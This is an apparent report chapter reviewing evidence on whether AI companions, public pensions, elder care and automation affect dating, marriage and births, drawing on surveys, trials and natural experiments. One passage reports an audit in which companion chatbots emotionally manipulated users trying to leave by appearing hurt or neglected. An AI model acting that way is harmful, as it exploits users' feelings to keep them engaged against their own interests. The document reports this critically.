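AI companions can draw many people away from their friends only if many people use them, and survey estimates of use vary widely. In some surveys, most young adults have tried one, while in others hardly anyone has an AI partner. Much of this variation comes from differences in the survey questions.

### Trying a chatbot, feeling attached and having an AI partner

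Some surveys count any conversation for company or comfort. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* covers social and emotional interactions with AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked about companionship, social interaction or emotional support. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) covers companion platforms such as Replika and Character.AI, where users chat with an invented character. Pew Research Center asked about companionship and emotional support separately, and Shimabukuro (2026) discusses the results.

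Other surveys cover attachment or romance. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* covers whether people have felt an emotional bond with a chatbot. In *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) asked young adults in relationships how often they chat with a romantic AI companion. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* covers young adults who are neither married nor cohabiting.

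| What people reported | Who answered | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI in the past year | UK adults | 33% (8% weekly, 4% daily) | Kirk and colleagues |
| Social or emotional interactions with AI | US adults online | 27% | Elon University |
| Ever using a companion platform | UK respondents | 20% (about 9% at least weekly) | *Large Language Models in the UK* |
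| Using chatbots for companionship | US adults | 4% | Pew, in Shimabukuro |
| Ever feeling an emotional or romantic connection | US adults | 6% | Verasight |
| Using a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month | US, aged 18–28 | 10% | Gallup, in Willoughby and colleagues |
| "Often" chatting with a romantic companion | US, aged 18–30, in a relationship | 15% | Willoughby and colleagues |
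| Having an AI romantic partner | US young adults, not married or cohabiting | under 1% | Institute for Family Studies |

Shimabukuro points out that asking ChatGPT for a limerick about a cat could count towards Elon's 27 percent, though few people would call that companionship. Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher, asked a broader question in a survey of the US and UK. Nearly 80 percent of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of chatbots for companionship, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) appear to cite the same survey, but describe it as covering "AI companions or chatbots", which could include people who use ChatGPT only for work. Fewer than 10 percent of people in Pasquarelli's survey felt attached, even among those aged 25 to 34, where the rate was highest.

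Most people who use an AI companion also have friends. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 and found that 33 percent had an AI companion and about 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Even if everyone without such a friendship had a companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have a close in-person friend.

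Counting only the users of companion apps would miss many people who turn to AI for company or support. Kirk and colleagues found that 68 percent of the UK adults who had done so used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 popular posts from an online forum for people with AI partners. Many members had started using a chatbot for something practical and only later come to see it as a partner.

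The figure of 15 percent for partnered young adults is probably too high. Willoughby and colleagues surveyed 2,431 people from commercial online panels, which attract some people who answer carelessly to collect the payment. Careless answers inflate estimates of any rare behaviour. When Pew Research Center asked a similar sample in 2022 whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12 percent of those under 30 said yes. Willoughby and colleagues used attention checks, but 15 percent of their sample described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, well above the usual share among young Americans. "Often" was also only the top option on a four-point scale, and the researchers believe it means at least once a month.

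The figure is much lower in a panel of Character.AI users. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked users to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords. Of the 331 people still using chatbots a year later, 3.3 percent (about 11 people) described a romantic or intimate bond at the start and 3.6 percent (about 12) at the end. Far more called the chatbot a supportive companion or a tool. These figures may be too low, since someone who role-plays a romance might call it entertainment. Still, it is hard to see how 15 percent of all partnered young adults could be regular romantic users if so few people on a leading companion platform describe a romance.

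None of these surveys measures how many people would have looked for a partner if they had not had an AI companion, and this is the most relevant group for births.

### Trials lasting three or four weeks

People who choose to use AI companions differ from people who don't, so the best way to measure the companions' effects is to assign people at random to use them or not. Researchers have run several such trials.

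Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either texting with Replika or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more.

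Some people in the Replika group reported that the chatbot had affected their relationships with family and friends. They tended to see it as more humanlike, and people who saw it that way tended to be those who most wanted company. The measure counted both helpful and harmful effects, so the result doesn't necessarily indicate harm. It also relied on people's own judgement of those effects.

A larger four-week experiment with 981 people compared different kinds of chatbot and conversation. Some people typed, while others talked to a neutral or a more engaging voice, and their conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. None of these differences significantly affected loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But everyone had a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether having one is better or worse than having none. *AI Companions as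 Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) also notes this limitation.

In the same experiment, people who used the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes. This result is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but people decided how much to use it. People may well chat more when they are lonely.

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged a relationship with its user. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model, to make it warmer and more personal, or colder and more formal. In their main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

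The warmer versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, with the gap falling to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Yet people who talked to them felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and became more inclined to seek AI companionship. Four weeks of conversation brought no detectable improvement in psychological or social health. Companions might therefore keep people coming back without making them less lonely. Most people might also get bored and stop, but the trial could not test this because it paid participants to continue.

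Real people seem to relieve loneliness better than AI companions do. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, describes an experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues in which people texted daily with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen peer. Only texting with a peer reduced loneliness over time. De Freitas objects that people in the peer group had briefly met face to face beforehand. In his own experiments, an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, but the relief was momentary and did not build up over a week of daily use.

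None of these trials measured whether anyone started dating or moved in with a partner, and they were too short to do so usefully. Suppose 10 percent of single people move in with a partner each year, and using an AI companion lowers that share by a fifth. In a four-week trial, about 0.77 percent of people without a companion would move in with a partner, compared with 0.62 percent of those with one, and researchers would need some 45,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In a one-year trial, the shares would be 10 and 8 percent, and about 3,200 people in each group would be enough.

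The trials also tested only small amounts of chatbot use. American teenagers spent 98 fewer minutes a day with friends in 2024 than in 2003. Ten minutes a day with a chatbot could account for only about a tenth of a drop that large, even if it all replaced time with friends. The trials therefore provide little evidence about people who talk to a companion all evening.

### Lonely people choose companions

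Following ordinary users for longer gives a better picture of heavy use, but it brings back the problem of who chooses a companion.

A survey could find that people with AI companions spend less time with friends even if the companions have not changed anyone's behaviour. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely and spend 30 minutes a day with friends, while the other 800 spend 90. If 40 percent of the lonely people and 10 percent of the others get a companion, each group will have 80 users. Users will then average 60 minutes a day with friends and non-users about 81. The 21-minute difference arises because the lonely people were more likely to get a companion.

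Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, heavier users spent less time with people in person. Those whose use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time, which would be about 20 minutes a day if the standard deviation of in-person time were two hours a day.

The researchers describe this as evidence consistent with displacement, but they measured in-person time only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether heavy users had cut back on seeing people or had always seen fewer. Their evidence on well-being is better because they measured it in both surveys. After accounting for initial well-being and later chatbot use, they found that initial use did not directly predict well-being a year later. Instead, heavier initial use predicted heavier use at the second survey,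 which was associated with lower well-being at that time. A bad year could have caused both the heavy use and the low well-being.

Almost two thirds of the original users also dropped out, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Those who returned had lower well-being at the start and were more often single. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but they couldn't adjust for any they hadn't measured.

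At the first survey, 59 percent of companion users were in a romantic relationship, and being single did not predict significantly heavier use a year later.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, could better test whether loneliness comes before chatbot use or after it, because they surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia four times over a year. The answer depended on how they measured loneliness. People who increased their use of chatbots for company later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly reduce connection.

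The broader measure is more relevant to meeting a partner, and its results favour the view that lonely people choose AI companions. It is also more stable, so a real decline may not show up within a year. Folk and Dunn advise against strong conclusions because their analysis was exploratory.

Chatbot use that comes before loneliness doesn't necessarily cause it. Suppose a woman's relationship starts to fail in March. She begins talking to a chatbot in April, moves out in June and reports feeling lonelier in July. The failing relationship caused both her chatbot use and her loneliness.

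A sudden change to a companion app would be a better test. In February 2023 Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, which distressed many users. If companions displace partners, some of those users should have started dating more in the following months, compared with users who had never wanted the feature. Researchers have studied the users' grief, but none appear to have checked whether they dated more.

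### Intentions to marry and have children

Researchers have asked companion users about marriage or children in only a few studies. In *Romantic Relationships with Virtual Agents and People's Marriage Intention in Real Life* (Archives of Sexual Behavior, 2025), Zhao, Jia and colleagues surveyed 503 people in China who had had a romantic relationship with a virtual character in the past year. Dolan describes the study in detail in *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* (2025).

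People who spent more time with their virtual partner felt closer to it, enjoyed the relationship more and felt more competent in it. Feeling closer went with less interest in marrying a real person, especially among men, but people who enjoyed the relationship and felt competent in it viewed marriage more favourably and were more confident they could get married. Virtual partners could therefore substitute for a spouse or give people practice for finding one.

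These results do not show which effect is larger, or whether either exists. Everyone in the survey had a virtual partner, so it could not compare them with people who had none. People who don't want to marry may simply become more attached to virtual partners. The researchers also recruited through players of romance games such as *Light and Night*, and people's reactions to scripted game characters are a poor basis for predicting their reactions to a chatbot that can discuss their day.

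The evidence on wanting children is even further removed from AI companions. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From virtual attachments to real-world fertility desires*, surveyed 612 players of *Chinese Parents*, a game about raising a child. Being absorbed in the game was linked to wanting children only indirectly, through players' feelings for the characters. These characters were also scripted, and the game simulates parenthood rather than romance.

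In *Digital Desire*, Grace, Li and Ajao-Rotimi reviewed 32 studies of AI relationships. They conclude that the trend towards these relationships "can have direct implications for fertility rates" by delaying partnerships and reducing sex between partners. That conclusion is stronger than their results, where they describe such effects only as plausible.

Interviews suggest how companions might affect the search for a partner. Chen and Hiniker spoke to 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI system. Some had learned to communicate better or become clearer about what they wanted from a partner. They also expected more of future partners, felt confident enough to wait for someone who would treat them well, and had less interest in dating people.

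The matching model used for dating apps predicts the same thing. Anna waited two and a half years on average when she and the people she met each accepted one in five. A companion makes being single more pleasant, which gives her less reason to settle. If she now accepts only one in six, her average wait rises to three years. If the people she meets also have companions and become equally choosy, it rises to 3.6 years. The wait grows even though everyone in this example still wants a human partner and spends as much time meeting people as before. But waiting may also help Anna avoid a bad relationship that would have ended before she had children.

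Companions could also affect people who already have a partner, which matters because most of the fall in first births in Finland happened among existing couples. Willoughby and colleagues found that regular users of romantic companions had less stable relationships and communicated less well with their partners. Thirty percent of regular users said their partner didn't know they used one. But the researchers acknowledge that people in unhappy relationships have more reason to look for comfort elsewhere. Also, 68 percent of users believed that companions improved their human relationships.

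Their figures on preferences also need careful reading because the summary of their report differs from the main text. In the summary, 50 percent of users wish their partner behaved more like the AI companion, while the main text gives 60 percent for frequent users. The proportion who find it easier to share feelings with a companion than with real people is 68 percent in the summary and 88 percent in the main text, though both figures supposedly describe regular users.

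### Pornography and video games

Young men had digital substitutes for some of what a partner offers long before chatbots existed. In *Are Pornography and Marriage Substitutes for Young Men?* (2014), the economists Michael Malcolm and George Naufal used US survey data from the early 2000s on men aged 18 to 35. They found that men who used the internet more were less likely to be married, and that the link was stronger for those who viewed pornography online. They used instrumental variables to argue that viewing pornography made men less likely to be married.

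The obvious alternative explanation is that single men watch more pornography because they are single, and that married men are less willing to admit to watching it. A convincing instrumental variable is hard to find because the factors that predict a young man's viewing, such as his religion, schooling and living arrangements, also predict whether he marries.

Broadband made pornography much easier to get, so if pornography were a strong substitute for marriage, marriage should have fallen fastest where broadband spread fastest. Bellou found the opposite among Americans in their twenties over nearly the same years. Her estimate is probably too large, and broadband also helped people meet, so pornography may still have prevented some marriages, but evidently not enough to produce a visible fall.

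Video games are a closer precedent for the time that companions take up. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2017), Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Erik Hurst studied American men aged 21 to 30, who after 2004 worked less and spent more time on games and other recreational computing. Gaming grew by more than it normally does when young men have more free time, and the economists attributed the excess to better games and computers. They estimated that these improvements explain about half of the increase in young men's leisure and lowered the men's working hours by 1.5 to 3 percent.

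For a 40-hour week, that is between 36 and 72 minutes. The result supports the idea that better entertainment at home can change how young men spend their time, including how much they work for pay. The economists did not study whether these men formed fewer couples. Their method could also overstate how much games improved. If going out had become more expensive or less fun, for example, gaming would have grown faster than expected even without better games.

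As with both precedents, the effect of AI companions may depend on what they replace. Grace and colleagues report that heavy users of pornography are more open to AI partners. For men who use it heavily, companions may mostly replace other screen time. Companions would then reduce in-person meetings only by keeping more people at home than earlier entertainment did, or by keeping the same people there for longer.

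### What would make a companion a closer substitute

AI companions already provide some of the company and reassurance that people look for in a partner. De Freitas argues that they surpass humans in some respects, because they are always available and don't seem to judge. In a survey he describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users felt less close to the chatbot than to any of the people they were asked about.

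An AI companion cannot conceive a child, pay half the rent or get up at night with a baby. *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children* (Petrova, 2025) describes people who role-play marriages and pregnancies with chatbots, and Grace and colleagues report that many users want to have children with their AI partner. Falling in love with a chatbot evidently does not always remove the wish for a family. A woman with an AI partner could have a child with donated sperm, while a man would need a surrogate, which is far more expensive and illegal in many countries. Other users may decide in their mid-thirties that they want a human partner, with fewer years left to find one and have children.

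De Freitas also suggests that companions could partly satisfy people's wish to care for someone. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them emotionally manipulated users who tried to leave, for example by making the chatbot appear hurt or neglected. Users may then stay because they feel responsible for the chatbot. He predicts that people who feel this way will withdraw more from human relationships, but nobody has tested this, or whether it affects the desire for children.

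Better voices and memory might make companions more convincing, though trials so far show little sign of it. The engaging voice in the four-week experiment with 981 people had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants whose chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations did not find it more engaging or likeable. But a month may be too short for memory to matter, and a companion that remembered a decade of shared history might be much harder to leave. Among the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed, some relationships ended because the companion lost its continuity, for instance by no longer behaving as the same character. Six of the 16 relationships were over, four of them within three months, and none had lasted more than two years.

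Giving AI companions a body would probably change more than giving them a better voice. In surveys reported in *What factors attract people to play romantic video games?* (Koike, Loughnan and colleagues, 2020), Japanese participants rated both touch and a humanlike voice as important in a relationship with a virtual character. Today's chatbots cannot provide touch, so someone who wants physical affection still has a reason to look for a person. A robot that could hold someone convincingly would weaken that reason, and evidence from text chatbots would then be a poor guide to how such robots affect births.

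## Pensions and children as security in old age

Old people have long relied on their grown children for money, care and company. Economists call the wish to have children for this support the old-age security motive. Public pensions replaced part of the support, so they are the closest precedent for AI systems that might provide old people with income, care or company. Pensions probably lowered births substantially in some poor rural populations, but mainly by reducing the number of third and later children, which most families in rich countries don't have.

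### What a child costs now and returns later

In a simple model, a couple's life has two periods. In the first they earn 100, and each child costs them 10 to raise. In the second they can no longer work, and each child gives them 8. They have no safe way to save. They want to avoid being poor in either period, which the model expresses by having them choose the number of children that maximizes the product of their two incomes.

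| Children | Left to live on now | Old-age income, no pension | Product | Old-age income, pension of 32 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 16 | 1,280 | 48 | 3,840 |
| 3 | 70 | 24 | 1,680 | 56 | **3,920** |
| 4 | 60 | 32 | 1,920 | 64 | 3,840 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | **2,000** | 72 | 3,600 |
| 6 | 40 | 48 | 1,920 | 80 | 3,200 |

Without a pension, the parents have five children. The fifth costs them a sixth of what they live on now but raises their old-age income by a quarter. With a guaranteed pension of 32, a fifth child would raise that income by only an eighth, and they stop at three.

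This example depends heavily on its assumption about saving. A child returns 8 for every 10 spent, so a couple with a bank account that only kept its value would save instead of having children for security. The security motive should be strongest where people have no bank they trust and no other asset that holds its value until they are old.

This couple wants children only for support in old age. Most parents also want children for their own sake, and a pension can raise births among these parents by making them richer. Suppose a couple who are able to save spend a fifth of their lifetime income on children, and can afford two children on an income of 100. A pension worth 32 raises their lifetime income to 132, so couples like them can now afford 2.6 children on average. The pension makes them richer only if somebody else pays for it. If their own contributions are worth as much as the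 pension, they have no more to spend on children than before.

### Namibia after apartheid

Rossi and Godard (2022), in *The Old-Age Security Motive for Fertility*, used the extension of Namibia's social pension in the 1990s to measure how much people have children for security in old age. Under apartheid, Black pensioners' payments depended on their ethnic group, and local officials left many people out. A 1992 law promised every resident over 60 the same pension, and from 1996 a private company delivered the money. Coverage rose from about half of those eligible in 1993–94 to 88 percent in 1998, when the pension was about three times the poverty line.

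The study uses difference-in-differences to compare Black Namibians outside the capital's region, where initial pension coverage ranged from 31 to 65 percent. In 1992 the TFR was just above six in regions with low coverage and just below five in those with high coverage. The gap shrank to 0.3 by 2000 and disappeared by 2006. After adjusting for wealth, urbanisation, child mortality, HIV and other differences, Rossi and Godard estimate that fertility fell by about 0.65 more children per woman in the groups that started with worse pensions. The difference was similar, at 0.5 to 0.75, among women who had finished having children, so women were not just postponing births. They stopped having children earlier, and the number of children women described as ideal also converged between the groups.

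Namibia became independent in 1990, and much else changed in those years. But the fertility gaps between rural and urban women, and between poor and rich women, were widening at the time, so general convergence is an unlikely explanation. The main analysis has only two years of births from before the law, but a version limited to women under 36 goes back to 1985 and shows no earlier convergence.

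Nearly all of the response came from groups where only 30 to 40 percent of old people had been getting a pension. Their fertility fell by about one child more than in groups that started at 40 to 50 percent, while groups that started higher still did no differently from those in the middle. To explain this, Rossi and Godard use a model in which parents want enough children to keep their risk of destitution below some limit, say 10 percent. If any one child can support them, and each does so with probability *s*, they need the smallest number *n* for which

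(1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.10

With *s* at 0.3, a couple needs seven children. If they have probability *p* of receiving a pension, the left side becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. They then need five children when *p* is 0.5 and none when it is 0.9. A couple who want five children anyway won't have fewer, however reliable the pension is. That would produce the Namibian pattern, though Rossi and Godard chose these values to fit that pattern.

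On these estimates, fertility in countries with meagre pensions, such as Kenya and Nigeria, would fall by about one child per woman if they paid at least half of their old people a pension at or above the poverty line. The estimated fall in Namibia was smaller and less certain among women who lived with someone over 60. Those households received pension money straight away, which may have made another child more affordable.

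### Brazil's rural workers

Brazil's 1991 reform was even more abrupt. Until then, rural workers needed proof of formal employment to get a pension, and no more than 6 percent of rural women had a formal job. Each household could draw only one pension, worth half the minimum wage, from age 65. Afterwards, women could retire at 55 and men at 60 on the full minimum wage, whether or not they had ever paid in. Danzer and Zyska (2023), in *Pensions and Fertility*, used surveys of 1.4 million women from 1981 to 1999 to compare women in rural occupations with women in urban ones, whose pensions hardly changed. They found that the reform lowered the yearly chance of a birth by 8 percent.

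| Women | Change in the yearly chance of a birth |
|---|---|
| Aged 15–29 | +2% (not statistically significant) |
| Aged 30–44 | −24% |
| No children yet | +10% |
| One child | +3% (not statistically significant) |
| Two children | −10% |
| Three children | −19% |
| Four children | −29% |
| At least one son | −18% |
| Only daughters | −2% (not statistically significant) |

The timing supports a pension effect. Births to rural and urban women moved in parallel through the 1980s, and placebo tests that assumed earlier reform dates found no effect. Sterilisation was the usual way for Brazilian women to stop having children. In the decade after 1986, it doubled among rural women and rose by a third among urban women.

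The rise in first births is hard to explain. Danzer and Zyska say only that first births did not fall, but the increase of 10 percent is statistically significant. Perhaps the prospect of a pension made young couples feel richer. Or rural and urban birth rates were diverging for some other reason, which would make the rest of the table less reliable too. The difference between mothers of sons and mothers of daughters doesn't show which explanation is right. Sons usually inherit the land in Brazil, so women without a son had a reason to keep having children, whatever had made rural families want fewer.

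Danzer and Zyska also estimate that the reform lowered completed fertility by 1.3 children within 20 years, but this figure is much less reliable. Between about 1980 and 2010, the average number of children fell by about half in both groups, from about 7.1 to 3.6 among rural women and from 4.8 to 2.3 among urban women. The estimate assumes that without the reform both averages would have fallen by the same *number* of children. They did so before 1991, but urban women were approaching two children, so their average had less room to keep falling. If one assumes equal percentage falls instead, the pension's estimated effect almost disappears. Danzer and Zyska advise caution about the later years, when Brazil also introduced Bolsa Família, a cash programme for poor families. The fall among women over 30 is easier to believe because it came soon after the reform.

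### A small pension in rural China

In 2000, fewer than 5 percent of old people in rural China received a pension and 48 percent depended on their families, according to *Heterogeneous Effects of Income on Physical and Mental Health of the Elderly*. The New Rural Pension Scheme reached all rural counties between 2009 and 2012. It paid at least 55 yuan (about $9) a month, or 28 percent of the median rural income per person.

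Two studies of the scheme differ on whether it reduced births. *Public pensions and family dynamics* (Guo, Huang and Wang, 2025) compared counties that joined at different times, and also used city residents as a comparison group. It found no effect on the number of newborns and suggests that China's birth limits left little room for an effect. *The fertility effects of public pension* (Shen, Zheng and Yang, 2020) found that women who enrolled had 0.12 fewer children by 2014 than they would have had otherwise.

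Shen and colleagues' comparison is a weaker design than the county comparison because enrolment was voluntary. The women who enrolled were on average a year and a half older and already had more children in 2010, so they had fewer births still to come, with or without a pension. Shen and colleagues adjusted for age and also matched similar women, which reduced the estimate to 0.08, but they had no earlier survey to check whether births in the two groups had previously followed the same trend. They also found the largest effects among better-educated and richer women, who should need their children's support least.

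The scheme seems to have changed what parents needed from their sons, even without changing the number of births. Guo and colleagues estimate that married sons became 5.2 percentage points less likely to live with their parents and 6.0 points less likely to help them physically, a fall of 42 percent. Help from married daughters did not change. They also estimate that the share of girls among newborns rose by 2.8 points, which would mean fewer parents felt they had to have a son. That estimate looks too large. In 2015, three years after the scheme had reached every county, rural China had 117.6 newborn boys for every 100 girls. If the estimate were right, there would have been about 130 without the pension.

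### Bismarck's Germany, Italy and whole countries

Pensions might also have helped lower births in countries that are now rich. Germany introduced compulsory health insurance, accident insurance and then, in 1891, a pension for workers who reached 70 or became disabled. Fenge and Scheubel (2017) attribute 15 percent of the fall in German fertility in the late nineteenth century to the pension. However, Guinnane and Streb (2019) found little effect in Prussia, where about two thirds of Germans lived.

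Fenge and Scheubel measured the effect of the pension alone, using 23 large districts in 1895 and 1907. Guinnane and Streb measured the combined effect of pension, health and accident insurance in about 450 small districts, and treated marriage separately from births within marriage. Their revised study, *The Introduction of Bismarck's Social Security System* (2021), extends the period to 1910 and partly reconciles the results. The pension by itself reduced marriages, and through them births, but health and accident insurance encouraged people to marry, and for workers who had all three the effects cancelled out. The smaller districts allow a finer comparison, so a pension effect of 15 percent is probably too high. But the revision also shows why a pension can lower births even when the welfare state as a whole appears to have no effect on them.

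Billari and Galasso (2009), in *What Explains Fertility?*, studied the opposite change. Italy cut future pensions in 1992 and 1995 for some workers and spared others. As Danzer and Zyska describe the results, households whose pension prospects worsened went on to have more children, even though the cuts also made them poorer, which should have lowered births. Age may explain part of the difference, because pension reforms usually spare people near retirement. The workers who lose out therefore tend to be younger, and younger couples have more children ahead of them. Italy's birth rate remained among the lowest in the world.

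The best-known estimate for whole countries comes from a model in *Fertility and Social Security*. Boldrin, De Nardi and Jones (2015) calculate that differences in pensions account for 55 to 65 percent of the differences in fertility between Europe and the United States. This result assumes that support flows from children to parents. If parents instead have children out of affection and pass money down to them, larger pensions hardly change births in the model. Rossi and Godard consider their Namibian results evidence for the first assumption. That is reasonable for Namibia, but in rich countries most parents give their children more money than they ever get back, so the second assumption seems closer to the truth there.

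### Where the motive is still strong

Only eight countries in sub-Saharan Africa have well-developed social pensions, and most have none. The motive to have children for security in old age is probably strongest there, and new income for old people could lower births most. In rich countries nearly everyone expects a pension. The Brazilian reform did not make childlessness more common or reduce first or second births, which make up most births in a country with a total fertility rate of 1.5.

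If governments used the profits of AI companies to pay every old person an income, it would work like Namibia's pension. (Payments to people of childbearing age would be different, since they could spend the money on children at once.) But for an old-age income to affect how many children couples have, they would have to believe in it decades before they received it. Most Brazilians learned what the 1991 reform meant by seeing older relatives get paid, and Rossi and Godard expect no response to a new pension until people trust it. Predictions that AI will make everyone rich are therefore unlikely to change family size in rural Nigeria until old people there are receiving the money.

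### Care and company from machines

A pension provides money but not physical help, so parents could still need care from their children in countries where they no longer need financial support. The Chinese results suggest that money and care are partly interchangeable, since sons gave less physical help once their parents had even a small income.

Li, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Does elderly care suppress women's fertility intentions?*, studied the home help, day care, meals and rehabilitation that Chinese cities began to pilot for old people from 2016. Using surveys from 2014, 2016 and 2018, they found that the average number of children women aged 20 to 45 considered ideal fell by 0.12 in pilot cities relative to women elsewhere. The fall was clear among women who already had children but not among those who had none, much as in Brazil.

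This comes from a question about the ideal family, so it does not directly measure births. The timing also raises doubts, because cities in the last group joined in May 2018 and the final survey began that July, so many women had little chance to see any new services. Li and colleagues suggest that the effect arose because women felt safer in their communities, joined pension schemes and became more satisfied with their finances, but they estimate that each of these explains at most about 5 percent of it.

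Care robots replace children's help less well than a visiting carer does. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots tended to employ more care workers. Robots that monitor residents or help to lift them make a carer's job easier, but they don't replace the carer. They might increase the supply of paid care and so reduce the need for help from a son or daughter, but no study appears to have tested whether people who expect robots to help with their care want fewer children.

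AI companions raise the question of whether machines could also replace children's company in old age. The relief from loneliness that De Freitas measured was brief, and few people would consider it equal to a visit from their daughter, who may also notice that her father has lost weight or argue with his doctor. AI systems could take over some of this and may greatly benefit a childless person of 80, but the prospect of such help wouldn't necessarily have changed that person's mind about children at 30. People who decide now will be old in the 2070s, so their beliefs about future machines matter more than what today's machines can do. A survey experiment could cheaply test the effect of such beliefs by describing reliable machine care to a random half of a sample of young adults and asking the whole sample how many children they want.

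### If pensions lose their tax base

AI could also strengthen the motive to have children as security in old age. Most public pensions are pay-as-you-go, meaning that today's workers pay for today's pensioners, largely through contributions from wages. If AI replaces many workers and governments don't tax the profits instead, there will be less money for pensions. Falling births also reduce pension funding, but more slowly. Danzer and Zyska calculate that about four fifths of the long-run cost of Brazil's reform comes from contributions lost because fewer people were born, and the rest from higher pensions. This estimate relies on their doubtful figure of 1.3 children.

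In the two-period example, cutting the pension from 32 to 16 raises the best number of children from three to four. If AI also lowers children's incomes so that each can give only 4 instead of 8, the best number returns to three. In the model of destitution, by contrast, parents want more children when each child is less likely to be able to help, because they need more chances that one will have work. When that likelihood falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the target without a pension rises from four children to seven.

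Couples in rich countries have alternatives that Namibian farmers lacked. Someone who expects AI to ruin the pension system can buy shares in the companies that profit from AI, which costs less than raising a child and doesn't depend on that child finding a job. The motive to have children for security in old age is more likely to return among people who can't save and no longer trust the state to pay.

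## Automation, young adults' earnings and family formation

Automation could affect births by changing what people in their twenties and thirties earn. This could happen much sooner than any effect of pensions, which change what parents expect in old age. Economists have measured how families responded to three shocks to local jobs. Births fell where Chinese imports took men's jobs and rose where the American fracking boom raised men's pay, but industrial robots left the total number of US births about the same. AI also threatens different jobs than robots do, including many that women hold.

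### From a lost job to a birth

A couple who lose a fifth of their income may put off having a child or decide against it. Couples who fear losing their jobs may also wait, because a child needs support for about twenty years.

Automation can also make people wait longer for steady work. If graduates take an extra year to find a stable job and therefore have their first child a year later, yearly births fall through the postponement effect.

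Automation's effect on marriage and births also depends on whether men or women lose work. The economist Gary Becker argued that couples gain from marriage partly because one partner can concentrate on earning and the other on the home. This gain shrinks when men's earnings fall towards women's. The sociologist William Julius Wilson argued that women have little reason to marry men without secure jobs, whatever the women earn. Both theories predict fewer marriages when men lose good jobs. Becker's also predicts more marriages and births when women lose theirs, because a mother then gives up less pay to raise a child.

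### How researchers calculate exposure to robots

There is no count of the robots in each American town. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, publishes only the number in each industry and country. Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, therefore estimated each area's exposure from the jobs people did there in 1990. For every industry, they multiplied two numbers and then added up the results:

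exposure = sum of (industry's share of local jobs in 1990) × (robots in that industry nationwide per 1,000 workers it had in 1990)

Suppose carmakers have 40 robots per 1,000 workers, textile mills have 1 and other employers have none. A town where a tenth of workers made cars in 1990 has an exposure of 0.1 × 40 = 4 robots per 1,000 workers, and a town where a tenth worked in textiles has an exposure of 0.1. If carmakers then increase their robots to 60 per 1,000 workers, exposure rises to 6 in the car town and stays at 0.1 in the textile town. Researchers can then compare how marriages and births change in the two towns.

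Companies tend to buy robots when business is good, which is also when people can better afford to marry. To separate the effect of robots from that of a strong economy, Anelli and colleagues used the spread of robots through the same industries in nine European countries as an instrumental variable. Their method still assumes that, without robots, family life in towns that make cars would have changed in the same way as elsewhere.

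### Robots and American families

Anelli and colleagues applied this measure to people aged 16 to 50 in 741 local labour markets, using surveys from 2005 to 2016. These are the estimated effects of 1.9 more robots per 1,000 workers:

| Outcome | Average | Change, in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 41.2% | −0.4 (not statistically significant) | −1% |
| Divorced | 9.8% | +0.9 | +9% |
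| Cohabiting | 3.9% | +0.4 | +10% |
| Women who had a baby in the past year | 5.9% | 0.0 (not statistically significant) | 0% |
| Women who had a baby and were married | 3.3% | −0.4 | −12% |
| Women who had a baby and were unmarried | 1.9% | +0.3 | +15% |

The national average rose by only 1.1 robots per 1,000 workers over the period, so a typical area would have seen a little over half of these changes.

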